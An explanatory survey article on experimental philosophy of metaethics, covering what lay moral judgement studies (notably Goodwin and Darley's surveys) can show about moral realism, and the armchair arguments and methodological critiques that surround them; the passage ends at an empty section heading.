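# Experimental philosophy of metaethics: what studies of lay moral judgement can and cannot show about moral realism

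## What moral realism claims and how lay opinion became evidence

Moral realism is the view that some moral statements are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. It belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what morality is rather than which acts are right. Philosophers have long assumed that ordinary people are realists, and many have counted this as evidence for realism. Since the early 2000s, psychologists and philosophers have tested this assumption with questionnaires, experiments and interviews, and most have found lay opinion messier than they expected. Whether such findings could bear on the truth of realism is a separate dispute.

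### One killing, three claims

Suppose a man smothers his sleeping neighbour for her savings, and someone who hears of it says, "That was wrong." *How to Measure Moral Realism* (Pölzler 2018) separates three claims that realists make about such remarks. First, the remark is truth-apt, meaning it can be true or false, just as "That was on a Tuesday" can. Second, some such remarks are true. Third, their truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes, so the killing would still have been wrong if the whole town had approved of it.

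Richard Joyce's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Anti-Realism*, illustrates this independence with a diamond that is made of carbon and worth, say, $1,000. If everyone came to think that it was not carbon, they would be mistaken, but if everyone came to think that it was worth more, it would be worth more. Realists hold that the wrongness of the killing is like the diamond's composition. They can grant that the killer's own mind matters to the verdict, since a man who smothers his neighbour by accident has done something different. But they deny that anyone's opinion of the act, including the killer's, settles whether it was wrong.

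Each rival view gives up one of the three claims. Non-cognitivists give up truth-aptness, because they think moral statements express attitudes rather than claims of fact. A. J. Ayer, who defended an early version of this view in 1936, thought that "Stealing money is wrong" amounts to saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone of voice, which is neither true nor false. Error theorists think that moral statements do make claims about objective facts, but that these claims are untrue because there are no such facts. Joyce compares error theorists to atheists, who can agree that "God loves you" is an assertion and still reject it.

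Relativists and subjectivists accept that some moral statements are true, but they think their truth depends on attitudes. For a relativist, "That was wrong" is true only relative to the standards of a culture or group. For a subjectivist, it is true only relative to an individual's attitudes, so a killer who feels no disapproval may be as correct when he says he did nothing wrong as someone who condemns him.

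| View | Can "That was wrong" be true or false? | Are some such statements true? | Do they stay true whatever anyone thinks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relativism | Yes | Yes, relative to a group's standards | No |
| Subjectivism | Yes | Yes, relative to an individual's attitudes | No |
| Error theory | Yes | No | Does not arise |
| Non-cognitivism | No | Does not arise | Does not arise |

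Not every philosopher includes the last column, independence from human thought, in the definition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005, revised July 2026), Geoffrey Sayre-McCord asks only whether moral claims purport to report facts and whether some of them are true. On his account, anyone who answers yes to both is a realist, and independence is a further claim that some accounts add. Joyce calls this minimal realism and the three-claim version robust realism. The choice matters for lay opinion, because a person who thinks "it was wrong, by our standards" is a realist on the minimal definition and an anti-realist on the robust one. Researchers who study lay opinion have mostly looked for the robust version. They usually call the attitude objectivism, which means treating a moral statement as true or false whatever anyone thinks of it.

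None of the five views determines which acts are wrong. People who agree on such first-order moral judgements can differ completely about metaethics, and an error theorist can want the killer locked up as much as anyone does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* gives the example of J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, who argued against objective values in the first chapter of his 1977 book and for a version of utilitarianism in most of the rest.

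### Independence is not scope

Whether a moral truth depends on minds is a separate question from whether it holds for everyone. Universalism, the view that the same moral standards apply to everyone, answers only the second. The two questions are easy to confuse because the most familiar kind of relativism denies both mind-independence and universality, but some views accept one and reject the other.

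Joyce describes someone who believes that different castes have different duties simply because the universe is that way. According to this person, moral facts vary from group to group, but nobody's opinion creates them. Joyce makes the same point about height in *Moral Objectivity and Moral Relativism*, a supplement to his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. John may be tall for a man and short for a professional basketball player, regardless of what anyone thinks.

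In the opposite combination, moral truths are universal but depend on a mind. Suppose that "good" meant "Caesar approves of it". The same things would then be good for everybody, but only because one man approved of them. Roderick Firth proposed a more serious theory of the same form, with an ideal observer in place of Caesar. Pölzler notes that such an observer might approve of one monkey's helping another at every moment in history, including the ages before there were any people. The help would then be good at all times, but its goodness would still consist in the observer's response.

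Joyce uses "relativism" for any view on which moral truth varies with a person or group, so his caste believer is both a relativist and a realist. The table uses a narrower sense, in which a group's own standards make its moral statements true, and relativism in that sense excludes realism. Philosophers also disagree about which of the two properties should be called "objectivity". Jeroen Hopster's *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* develops an account on which moral claims can be objective by holding from every standpoint, even though they rest on our attitudes. Given this disagreement, it would be unsurprising if, as Joyce thinks, many surveys of lay realism had measured beliefs about scope by mistake.

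### Different customs, different truths?

A similar mistake is to infer from the fact that cultures differ that moral truth differs with them. Herodotus writes that the Persian emperor Darius asked the Greeks at his court what price would persuade them to eat their dead fathers, and they answered that no price would. Darius then asked some Indians what would make them willing to burn theirs, and they cried out in horror. Herodotus concluded that custom is king of all.

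The story illustrates what Christopher Gowans, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), calls descriptive moral relativism, the empirical claim that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality. Metaethical relativism goes further, implying that "Burning the dead is wrong" may be true relative to one society and false relative to the other, but is not true or false absolutely.

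A realist can accept Herodotus's whole account and still reject that conclusion. One side may have been mistaken. Or both sides may have held that one must honour one's father and disagreed about what becomes of a soul, which would make their quarrel religious. Most arguments for metaethical relativism therefore need a further premise, that some moral disagreements could not be settled by any amount of reasoning. People have often overlooked the need for this premise. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association declared both that moral values are relative to cultures and that no culture's values can be shown to be better than another's, but a catalogue of customs could not establish that by itself. The advice to tolerate other societies' customs is a separate matter, since it is a first-order judgement about how to behave.

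### Why ask ordinary people?

Metaethicists care about lay opinion because they want to explain the moral judgements ordinary people make, though it is not obvious that they should settle questions by asking those people. In *Aspects of Folk Morality*, Hagop Sarkissian (2016) borrows Michael Gill's description of the usual method. Philosophers first gather commonplace moral judgements, turns of phrase and platitudes, then look for the theory that best makes sense of them. At the gathering stage, almost all philosophers, whatever theory they end up with, report that ordinary people take morality to be objective.

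Whether morality seems objective to ordinary people matters to several positions in metaethics. According to *Realism, Moral* (Sayre-McCord, 2013), realists see themselves as defending common sense. Some of them offer a presumptive argument that because morality seems objective to people, there is some reason to believe that it is. If it does seem objective, relativists have to explain why so many people are wrong about their own morality. Error theorists also need it to seem objective, because they hold that people's moral judgements aim at objective facts that don't exist.

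The claim that ordinary people are moral realists is also less secure than its popularity suggests. Two entries in the same encyclopedia disagree about it. Sayre-McCord writes that by all accounts realism can plausibly claim to have common sense on its side, while Joyce finds it "radically unclear" how far common sense embraces the objectivity of moral facts. Part of the trouble is that the claim can mean at least three things.

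The claim that ordinary people are moral objectivists can mean that they hold the view when asked. Suppose we tell a student that two people disagree about whether smothering a neighbour was wrong. If she says that one of them must be mistaken, we count her as an objectivist. Surveys bear directly on the claim in this sense, provided she understood the question, but they record her first response. Hopster (2019), in *The meta-ethical significance of experiments about folk moral objectivism*, points out that when philosophers attribute commitments to people, they usually mean the ones people would endorse on reflection, and some critics of surveys think that only a Socratic conversation could reveal those.

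It can also mean that people's practice presupposes realism, whatever they profess. The same student might tell a survey that morality is all opinion and then spend the evening arguing that her flatmate was wrong to read her letters, offering reasons and expecting them to count, as few people do when they disagree about ice cream. The evidence for or against this reading is people's conduct, including how they argue, what they treat as a correction and whom they defer to. That evidence is mixed. Joyce mentions that people seem unwilling to defer to experts when they form moral views, which is odd if they think they are looking for facts that some people know better than others.

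Or it can mean that moral words purport to refer to objective facts. On this reading, the speaker's own opinion has the least authority. People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was H2O, and even someone who denied that it was H2O was still talking about H2O. Some realists think that "good" might likewise refer to a property that nobody could discover by reflecting on the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* warns that the meaning of moral terms may be opaque to the people who use them, so researchers have to approach it indirectly, for instance by asking when two speakers seem to contradict each other. A community of sincere relativists could in principle speak a language whose moral words purport to refer to objective facts, and so be wrong about what their own words mean.

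### Experimental philosophy and the two steps

Experimental philosophy collects data to test the empirical claims on which philosophical arguments rest. Its usual method is a questionnaire that gives people without philosophical training a short story and asks for their judgement, but Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026) show in *Experimental Philosophy* that the field is wider than that. Eric Schwitzgebel wanted to know whether studying ethics makes people behave better, so he checked the holdings of 32 academic libraries and found that ethics books were more likely to be missing than comparable books from other parts of philosophy. The closest parallel to the case of moral realism concerns free will. Robert Kane wrote in 1999 that most ordinary people start out believing that free will is incompatible with determinism. When Eddy Nahmias and colleagues tested this in 2006, participants tended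 to judge that someone who steals a necklace in a deterministic universe still acts freely. Later experimenters have disputed the result, mostly by varying the story.

Arne Naess surveyed non-philosophers about truth in 1938, and in the 1950s Richard Brandt and John Ladd did fieldwork in Native American communities to pursue their own questions about relativism. Experimental philosophy in its present form dates from a handful of papers between 2001 and 2003, and it reached metaethics almost at once. In 2004 Shaun Nichols asked participants about two characters who disagree over whether it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it. *The psychology of meta-ethics*, by the psychologists Goodwin and Darley (2008), opened with the question "How do lay individuals think about the objectivity of their ethical beliefs?", and most later work builds on its methods or criticizes them. Pölzler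 counted around twenty studies in 2018, and Pölzler and Wright (2019) referred to several dozen in *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*.

According to Pölzler's *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism* (2016), some defenders of moral realism have claimed that psychological research shows ordinary people experience morality much as realists describe it. They take that experience as a prima facie reason to believe that realism is true.

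The step from data to lay belief fails if participants misread the questions, or if their answers show that they are realists in one of the three senses when the argument needs another. The step from lay belief to moral truth can fail even when the data are perfect, because many people can share a mistake. Realists cannot rule this out, since on their own account the killing would have been wrong even if everyone had approved of it. Consensus therefore cannot be what makes a moral statement true. It could still be evidence of the truth, as open umbrellas are evidence of rain, but realists would then need to give some reason to think that people are reliable judges of this question.

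## What philosophers inferred from the armchair, and whether they may

Long before anyone ran a survey, philosophers had concluded that ordinary people are moral realists. They based this on how people talk and argue, and on how moral questions struck the philosophers themselves. *Folk Moral Relativism*, by Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, lists Simon Blackburn, David Brink, J. L. Mackie, Russ Shafer-Landau and Michael Smith among those who share the conclusion. Brink thinks ordinary people are right, while Mackie thought they were mistaken.

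### Grammar, argument and experience

People say "Murder is wrong" as flatly as they say "Murder is common". As Sarkissian points out, nobody says that murder is wrong only insofar as one values human life. If people thought moral truth depended on somebody's standards, one might expect them to mention those standards now and then, but they seldom do.

David Brink, in *Moral realism and the foundations of ethics*, holds that people begin as realists about the physical world and about the unobservable things in well-confirmed scientific theories, and give this up only when objections persuade them that it was naive. He thinks the same is true of ethics: "We begin as (tacit) cognitivists and realists about ethics." (A cognitivist takes moral statements to express beliefs, which can be true or false.) The word "tacit" allows someone to be a realist without ever having put the view into words.

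Smith's evidence is the way people argue about morality. In a passage of *The Moral Problem* (1994) that Sarkissian quotes, Smith writes that ordinary people seem to think that moral questions have correct answers, that objective facts make those answers correct, and that we can discover those facts by talking and arguing. He adds that if one person says an act is right in certain circumstances and another says it isn't, we think at most one of them is speaking truly. Frank Jackson similarly argues that we bother to debate moral questions because we expect enough critical reflection to bring the two sides to agree.

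Mackie wrote in 1977 that a person who wonders whether it would be wrong to do research connected with biological warfare wants to know whether the work would be wrong in itself, not whether he would enjoy it or come to approve of it. Mackie concluded that ordinary moral thought has a claim to objectivity built into it. As an error theorist, he also held that this claim is false.

David McNaughton and Jonathan Dancy start from what moral experience is like. When someone watches a man smother his neighbour, the wrongness seems to belong to the act, much as its suddenness does. She doesn't seem to notice a feeling in herself and then report it.

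None of this is strong evidence by itself. "January is a winter month" has no qualifier either, though it is true in Oslo and false in Sydney. Sarkissian and colleagues use the example to show that people who understand that a claim is relative may still state it without a qualifier when they are thinking only of their own hemisphere. The evidence from argument is also weak, because two relativists who share most of their standards can still argue about what those standards imply, and each can hope to persuade the other.

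Some everyday reactions also point away from realism. David Wong describes a "moral ambivalence" that sets in when someone we respect, who is as informed and reasonable as we are, reaches a very different moral judgement. We may then stop thinking that ours is the only right one. David Velleman's example is *vranyo*, a Russian practice of telling tall stories. The teller doesn't quite expect to be believed, but does expect listeners to keep a straight face. Velleman guesses that outsiders will at most be glad not to live among people who do this, and may even envy them a little. Few would insist that the Russians are wrong about a moral fact.

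### Enoch's three tests

David Enoch makes a more careful case from the armchair in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*. He writes for readers who believe they are relativists or subjectivists and tries to show them from their own reactions that they are not.

He begins with a joke borrowed from Christine Korsgaard. A child says he is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. The joke works because the child imagines liking spinach but judges that situation by the dislike he would no longer have. His dislike was his only reason for avoiding spinach, so if he liked it, he would have no reason to avoid it.

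Enoch then applies the same form of remark to other subjects. A woman says that she is glad she wasn't born in the Middle Ages, because she would have believed that the earth is at the centre of the universe, and that is false. This isn't funny. She too judges an imagined situation by a belief she would not have had in it, but she is entitled to, since the earth's position doesn't depend on what she believes. A man who grew up in the United States in the late twentieth century says that he is glad he wasn't born in the eighteenth, because he would have accepted slavery and racism, and they are wrong. Enoch finds this about as unfunny as the remark about the Middle Ages. He infers that we treat the wrongness of racism, like the earth's orbit, as something our opinions don't determine.

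The inference can be challenged because the contrast has another possible explanation. The man may simply disapprove of slavery in every situation he can imagine, including those in which he would have approved of it himself, whereas the child objects to eating spinach only while he dislikes it. That difference would explain why only the child is funny, without requiring a belief in moral facts that exist independently of us. Enoch grants that many philosophers who reject such facts still want their theories to pass his tests, and he leaves open whether those theories do.

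Another of Enoch's tests concerns what disagreement feels like. Arguing over whether bitter chocolate is better than milk chocolate feels like stating a preference and perhaps nudging the other person towards it. Arguing over whether human actions contribute to global warming feels like trying to find an independent truth. Enoch asks readers to imagine arguing about abortion, or another moral issue they care about, and insists that they imagine being one of the two people arguing. He finds that it feels exactly like the argument about global warming, and thinks he can "rather safely predict" that his readers will agree. He says the same is true of deciding alone, since wondering whether to have an abortion is more like wondering whether a hybrid car would do less damage to the climate than like wondering which chocolate to buy.

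Enoch's choice of abortion as an example was risky, because most students in Goodwin and Darley's 2008 study had classed a statement about it as an opinion or attitude rather than as true or false. This result makes his prediction look less safe, but it doesn't refute him, because the students were filling in a form rather than arguing with someone.

Enoch's remaining test asks whether something would still have been true if our beliefs and practices had been different. If everyone wore top hats and thought them smart, top hats would not be out of fashion. If everyone thought smoking harmless, it would still cause cancer. And if everyone approved of discriminating against women, Enoch says, the discrimination would still be wrong, which is why we would want such a society to change. Because the test varies the opinions of a whole society, it bears on relativism as well as subjectivism. But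 the rival explanation applies here too, since people may be judging the imagined society by the standards they now have.

Enoch thinks the tests establish, tentatively, only that moral talk aspires to objectivity. He points out that for many believers religious talk would pass them as well, which doesn't make any religion true. Smith has become more cautious. Looking back on *The Moral Problem* in 2024, he distinguished folk metaphysics from fundamental metaphysics and said that his views on the metaphysical ambition of metaethics had perhaps changed the most.

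### Whose ears?

Enoch's evidence is largely how things sound to him, though he invites readers to try the jokes on their friends. Pölzler and Wright find that when philosophers have cited evidence for claims about lay opinion, it has often come from introspection, as with McNaughton and Dancy, or from unsystematic observation of students and acquaintances, as with Brink. Classroom impressions are also awkward evidence for realism because, as Enoch remarks at the start of his essay, many people today seem to think they are relativists or subjectivists. Many students will therefore sound like anti-realists, and a philosopher can count them as realists only by giving more weight to their moral practice than to what they say about morality.

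Nadelhoffer and Nahmias, in *The Past and Future of Experimental Philosophy*, name several biases that could distort philosophers' impressions of what ordinary people think. People look for evidence that confirms what they already believe and tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. Philosophers may be more prone to these biases than most, because they have long training in a theory and cite common opinion to support it. Stephen Stich and Jonathan Weinberg complained in 2001 that philosophers were generalizing about everyone from the intuitions of high-status Western men with advanced degrees in philosophy. Sarkissian raises a worry more specific to moral realism. Most people in English-speaking cultures have believed in a God who lays down a fixed moral law. If their moral talk sounds objectivist, religion may be the reason, and philosophers might have heard something different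 elsewhere.

Bias towards one's own theory can't be the whole explanation, however. Blackburn concedes that ordinary people talk like realists, even though his form of non-cognitivism would be easier to defend if they didn't. Such concessions deserve some weight, but less than they otherwise would, because the philosophers who make them have read the same books and may not have reached their views independently.

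The examples are as narrow a sample as the speakers. Enoch uses slavery, racism and discrimination against women, and tells any reader who disagrees about discrimination to substitute a moral judgement he is confident of. This selects for strongly held, widely shared judgements, which survey researchers have found people are most inclined to treat as objective. Suppose we apply the spinach test to something more contested, and a man says he is glad his parents weren't vegetarians, because he would have grown up thinking it wrong to eat bacon, and it isn't. Some readers will find this sensible, and others will find it funny in the same way as the child's remark about spinach.

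### Why a questionnaire might miss the target

Even if a philosopher's own sense of ordinary usage is a poor sample, Antti Kauppinen (2007) argues in *The Rise and Fall of Experimental Philosophy* that asking more people would be no improvement. He agrees with experimental philosophers that claims about ordinary concepts must fit how ordinary speakers use those concepts, but he thinks the experimenters have misunderstood the claims.

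When a philosopher writes that "we would say" something about a case, experimenters take it as a prediction of what most people will say when they read the case. Kauppinen takes it as a claim about what people would say if they were competent with the concept, thought the case through in good conditions, and were influenced only by the meanings of the words. He calls these judgements robust intuitions, and thinks surveys collect only surface intuitions.

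He explains the demand for competence with an example from Saul Kripke. Some people regularly forget to carry when they add large numbers. They still mean addition by "plus", and they would admit their mistake if we showed it to them. A whole community could make the same mistake, so we cannot learn what rule its members are trying to follow by counting their answers. By the same reasoning, even if most people said that two parties to a moral dispute could both be right, they might be misapplying their own word "right".

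Good conditions require time, attention and a cool head. As for meaning, what people are willing to say depends on what their words would suggest as well as on what the words mean. Kauppinen recalls Gilbert Ryle's claim that people call an action voluntary or involuntary only when it seems to be somebody's fault. Even if they do, a man who ate his lunch yesterday ate it voluntarily. Saying so would just be odd, because it would suggest that he usually has to be forced. Similarly, a study participant might avoid calling a stranger "mistaken" because it sounds rude.

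Kauppinen adds an argument about split results. Shaun Nichols had asked students whether a psychopath who says he knows that hurting people is wrong, but doesn't care, really understands that it is wrong. About 85 per cent said yes. Kauppinen argues that if such answers don't reveal the concepts of the people who give them, there was no point in asking. If they do, the 85 per cent and the 15 per cent have different concepts and aren't disagreeing at all, which he finds absurd. An experimenter could reply that the minority has misapplied a concept that everyone shares, but would then need some reason other than numbers for siding with the majority.

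Kirk Ludwig and Ernest Sosa raised related objections in 2007. Ludwig held that untrained people often cannot give an answer based only on their grasp of a concept, and that philosophers have more practice at doing so. Sosa pointed out that participants may fill in a story differently or understand its key word differently, so opposite answers do not necessarily show that they disagree.

Garrett Cullity, in *As You Were?*, reaches a similar verdict on surveys but holds that the meaning of moral words is still an empirical matter. We don't settle whether whales are fish by polling the public, he writes, because a poll would reveal only people's rudimentary theories of fish. People who use a word competently can still define it badly. He thinks we should instead observe how people use moral words and then work out a theory that separates correct from incorrect use. This counts against asking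 people outright whether morality is objective, but less against asking them whether a speaker in a particular dispute has made a mistake, which is closer to using moral words than to defining them.

### The experimenters' replies

Nadelhoffer and Nahmias answer Kauppinen partly by pointing out that experimenters already give participants time, put questions in random order, ask for explanations and exclude people who fail comprehension questions about the story. With a large enough sample, individual lapses of attention tend to cancel out.

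They add that this works only if there are no widespread mistakes of one particular type. In the case of moral realism, that condition is the central issue. If most participants took "she is mistaken" to mean "she has no right to her opinion", a larger sample would only make the wrong answer more precise.

Their better reply is that experimenters can test for a suspected distortion once someone has named it. Joshua Knobe told people in Central Park about a company chairman who starts a programme for profit, knowing that it will harm the environment and not caring. Of those asked, 82 per cent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, 77 per cent said he did not help it intentionally. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suspected that people said "intentionally" in the harmful case because denying it would have suggested he wasn't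 to blame. Alfred Mele thought participants wrongly assumed that anyone who is to blame for something must have done it intentionally, and predicted that telling them otherwise would change their answers.

Experimenters then gave participants stories about drunk drivers before asking about cases like Knobe's. Nearly all participants judged that the driver was to blame for the deaths but had not caused them intentionally. Yet they answered the later questions just as people who had not read the stories did. Kauppinen had called it practically impossible to separate what words mean from what they suggest in a survey of amateurs, but this experiment ruled out at least one version of that worry.

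Nadelhoffer and Nahmias also accept Kauppinen's preferred method, which is to talk with people, press them on apparent inconsistencies and see what they still say at the end. They propose to do it under controlled conditions, with many participants and a systematic way of coding and comparing the answers. Nichols and Knobe had already made a start. They went back to some participants who had given apparently contradictory answers about responsibility in a universe where earlier events determine everything, and asked how they would resolve the conflict.

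Deciding who should count as competent is harder. Kauppinen objects that an experimenter who screens out incompetent participants has already decided what the concept is. Nadelhoffer and Nahmias see no harm in that. They suggest that each philosopher state what competence requires, so that the experimenter can report what people say under those conditions. That seems right, but the finding is only as good as the conditions. If a researcher excluded everyone who thinks both sides of a dispute about murder could be right, on the ground that they don't understand "wrong", the researcher would find that all competent speakers are objectivists.

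Kauppinen's argument about split results is weaker than his other points. An answer can be evidence about someone's concept even if it is not infallible, and it is not always absurd to suppose that two groups have different concepts. Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski asked people to explain their answers to cases like Knobe's and found signs of two concepts of intentional action, one centred on what the agent was aiming at and the other on what he foresaw.

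In *Intuitions, reflective judgments, and experimental philosophy*, Hannon (2018) agrees with the critics that philosophers are usually interested in the judgements people reach on reflection and that a simple survey is a poor way to find them. But he holds that what people would conclude on reflection is itself an empirical question. His example is the principle that people ought to do only what they can do. Experimenters had described a man who deliberately stays at home until it is too late to keep a noon appointment, and participants agreed that he ought to keep it, apparently rejecting the principle. When Hannon discussed the case with students, several said they had meant that the man ought to have been there at noon, which is compatible with the principle.

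Hannon admits that it is hard to tell whether a student in such a discussion is clarifying what she meant, changing her mind or taking a hint from the teacher. He asked students to explain their answers before he offered any interpretation, but calls this a weak safeguard. Kauppinen also says that dialogue always risks leading the witness. The risk would be considerable if the philosopher conducting the conversation were convinced that everyone is a realist.

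In their 2026 encyclopedia entry, Sytsma and colleagues, who refer readers to a 2016 book by Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood, describe how experimenters can proceed from there. Every study relies on assumptions that link its data to a philosophical claim, such as that a relativist would say "both could be right". Those assumptions can be tested too, and experimenters often vary the materials and methods of earlier studies to find out when a result holds. This doesn't guarantee that they will ever reach robust intuitions, but they can design a new questionnaire to test an objection to an earlier one.

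### The linguist's ear

Defenders of armchair philosophy sometimes compare themselves to linguists. Noam Chomsky and his followers built theories of grammar largely on their own sense of which sentences sound right, and English speakers don't need a poll to know that "cat the sat" isn't English. Kauppinen makes a related comparison with manners. We know how far from someone it is polite to stand because we have spent years among people who corrected us, and he thinks we know how to apply our concepts for the same reason.

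The comparison with linguists helps the armchair philosopher up to a point. A linguist reports how a sentence strikes her, which takes only the ability to speak the language. Enoch does much the same when he reports that a joke falls flat. But Smith's remark that people seem to think objective facts make moral answers correct is a theory about what their reactions mean, and having reliable reactions doesn't make anyone good at interpreting them. A linguist's judgements are also evidence about her own dialect. Where speakers might differ, she needs other people's judgements, and linguists have increasingly turned to systematic surveys of ordinary speakers. Whether speakers differ is what is in dispute about moral talk.

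Kauppinen's best evidence for armchair methods is a debate in which philosophers corrected one another. Charles Stevenson claimed in 1937 that you have not convinced a man that stealing is wrong until he disapproves of it. Henry David Aiken replied that he could recognize Tchaikovsky's music as good, because discriminating people find it moving, without any urge to listen to it. R. M. Hare answered that people sometimes use "good" in inverted commas, to mean what others call good. Today both sides largely accept the same cases, including that a depressed person may sincerely judge that she ought to act and feel no motivation to do so. There was no comparable debate over whether ordinary people are moral realists, because philosophers of nearly every school assumed they were, and few had reason to look for counterexamples.

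Armchair philosophers have their strongest case when they claim that people argue, feel regret and react to Enoch's jokes as though moral truth didn't depend on them, whatever they might say in a survey. This is a claim about practice, so no number of professed relativists refutes it. But it is also a claim about other people, and researchers can ask them whether they find the jokes funny. Pölzler and Wright report that Lieuwe Zijlstra has since put versions of the joke and the counterfactual question to lay participants.

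Experimenters can say that a philosopher who reports what everyone would conclude on reflection has made a prediction, without claiming that a questionnaire reveals the meaning of "wrong". Kauppinen imagines infinitely patient speakers at the end of a conversation with a "Super-Socrates" who never misleads them. Nobody has held that conversation, and the only way to learn how it would go is to hold the best approximations we can manage with people who have not read metaethics.

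## Surveys that ask about truth and disagreement

Psychologists began with written surveys, which were much quicker than long conversations. Goodwin and Darley wanted questions that students could answer without having heard of metaethics. They borrowed Michael Smith's idea that in a moral disagreement at least one person must be mistaken, and asked whether students agreed. They did not ask students outright whether they were objectivists, because each student might understand the question differently and the researchers could not know how.

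### Bank robbers and bathrobes

In the first experiment, 50 Princeton undergraduates rated 26 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Some statements were factual (Boston is further north than Los Angeles), some ethical (robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad), some about social convention (it is wrong to wear pyjamas and a bathrobe to a seminar), and some about taste (Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton). After each rating, the students said whether the statement was true, false, or "an opinion or attitude".

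The students then worked on something unrelated while the experimenter looked through their answers and chose, for each student, five statements on which that student had a strong view. Two were ethical and one came from each of the other groups. The student then read that a previous participant sharply disagreed with her about each of the five. In this disagreement task she could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither of them was, that she herself might be mistaken and the other person correct, or something else. The form asked what she would privately think, not what she would be willing to say to the other person. This partly addresses the worry that people avoid calling a stranger mistaken because it sounds rude.

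Goodwin and Darley combined the two answers into a score from 1 to 3. Suppose a student strongly agrees that the bank robbery is bad, calls the statement true, and later says that the person who disagrees is surely mistaken. She scores 3, which they call fully objective. She also strongly agrees that it is wrong to cheat on a lifeguard exam, but she calls this an opinion while still saying that the person who disagrees is surely mistaken, so she scores 2. Her average for the two ethical statements is 2.5. She scores 1 on the statement that Bill Clinton is a better public speaker than George W. Bush, because she calls it an opinion and thinks nobody need be mistaken about it.

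She would also have scored 2 on cheating if she had called the statement true but allowed that neither person need be mistaken. A subjectivist could reasonably say this. The answer "it's only an opinion, but you're mistaken" is harder to interpret, and Goodwin and Darley suspected that people who gave it were wavering or confused. Of the 28 ethical answers that scored 2 in this experiment, 17 were of this second kind.

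The average scores were 2.91 for facts, 2.56 for ethics, 2.00 for conventions and 1.34 for taste. Half of the 100 ethical answers were scored as fully objective, and only 11 scored 1. By these figures, the students treated morality much more like geography than like a preference in singers.

### The spread behind the average

The truth task, which covered every statement, gave less clear-cut results. Goodwin and Darley worried that some students had used "true" to mean "I'm sure" and "opinion" to mean "I'm not", so in a second experiment they asked instead whether there could be a correct answer as to whether the statement was true. This experiment had 76 participants, all but five of them Princeton undergraduates. The table gives the results for some of the statements.

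| Statement | Average agreement, first experiment (1 to 6) | Called it true, first experiment | Saw a correct answer, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening fire on a crowded street is bad | 5.79 | 68% | not used |
| Robbing a bank for a holiday is bad | 5.77 | 61% | 83% |
| Cheating on a lifeguard exam is wrong | 5.72 | 58% | 83% |
| Racial discrimination is wrong | 5.86 | 54% | 79% |
| Giving anonymously to charity is good | 5.42 | 36% | 51% |
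| Helping a dying friend to die is permissible | 4.36 | 8% | 17% |
| Embryonic stem cell research is permissible | 4.58 | 2% | 24% |
| Early abortion is permissible | 4.12 | 2% | 22% |
| Running a red light because you are late is wrong (convention) | 5.54 | 80% | 86% |
| Clinton is a better speaker than Bush (taste) | 5.52 | 12% | 26% |

The new wording raised the figure for every ethical statement that appeared in both experiments, but the gap between robbery and abortion stayed about the same. Only 13 of the 50 students in the first experiment put all eight ethical statements in the same category, and only 9 of the 76 did so in the second.

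Strength of agreement explains only part of the gap. Students tended to be more objectivist about the ethical claims they agreed with more strongly. But they were about as sure that Clinton was the better speaker as that giving to charity was good, and they were still much less likely to call the claim about Clinton true.

Goodwin and Darley later looked for other reasons why people are more objectivist about some moral beliefs than others. In follow-up work that they describe in *The Perceived Objectivity of Ethical Beliefs* (2009), participants judged twelve moral beliefs. They were no more objectivist about assault and cheating than about symbolic wrongs such as desecrating a 9/11 memorial. They were more objectivist about both kinds of wrong than about good deeds such as a risky swim to rescue someone, and least objectivist about abortion and euthanasia. These differences remained after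 the researchers controlled for how strongly people agreed with each belief.

The red light is a more awkward case, because Goodwin and Darley classed it as a social convention, yet students were more likely to call it true than any of the ethical statements. In both experiments, participants also called conventions as a group true more often than ethical statements. Goodwin and Darley reply that traffic rules are not typical conventions, because a society's choice of rule is arbitrary but a great deal depends on everyone following it. That is fair, but it means that the ranking of ethics above convention depends on which conventions the researchers chose.

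### Which statements reached the disagreement task

The same problem affects the average of 2.56. Goodwin and Darley gave students the disagreement task only for statements they felt strongly about, because they wanted opinions of similar strength in every group. As a result, nine in ten of the ethical statements that students saw at this stage of the first experiment were about cheating, robbery or gunfire. One student saw the statement about assisted death, and none saw those about abortion or stem cell research.

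Anyone who calls a statement an opinion can score at most 2 on it. In the first experiment 92 per cent of students called the abortion statement an opinion, so its average could not have exceeded 2.08, even if all of them had then said that a person who disagreed was surely mistaken. That is hardly above the 2.00 for pyjamas, first names and talking in lectures. The average would have been lower if some had said that neither person need be mistaken, as seems likely.

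The score of 2.56 describes how Princeton students regard flagrant wrongs, not how they regard morality as a whole. The contrast with taste is more secure, because students also felt strongly about the taste statements and still scored 1.34 on them. The contrast with convention is weaker. When Goodwin and Darley subtracted strength of agreement from the scores, the difference between ethics and convention was no longer statistically reliable in the first experiment, though it was in the second. In the second experiment, ethics averaged 2.60 and facts 2.70, which was not a reliable difference. But most of those participants had a statement about human evolution as their fact instead of the one about Boston, and they were slightly less objectivist about evolution.

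Religion also accounted for some of the differences between students. At the end of both experiments they ticked the reasons they had for their moral beliefs, and those who ticked "ordained by a supreme being" tended to score higher on ethics. In the two experiments combined, the 84 participants who didn't cite God averaged 2.43. The 27 who cited God but thought there could be right and wrong without one averaged 2.65, and the 12 who cited God and denied or doubted that there could be averaged 2.95, almost the maximum. That last group is very small, but the association appeared again in a web survey of 247 Princeton students, where grounding morality in God predicted objectivism better than simply believing in God did, and political attitudes didn't predict it.

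That survey described a man who gives a tenth of his income to charity, a woman who invents an alibi for a friend, and a woman who has an abortion because she can't afford a child. Students' objectivism scores on the three stories correlated so weakly that Goodwin and Darley analysed each story separately.

### One dataset, two readings

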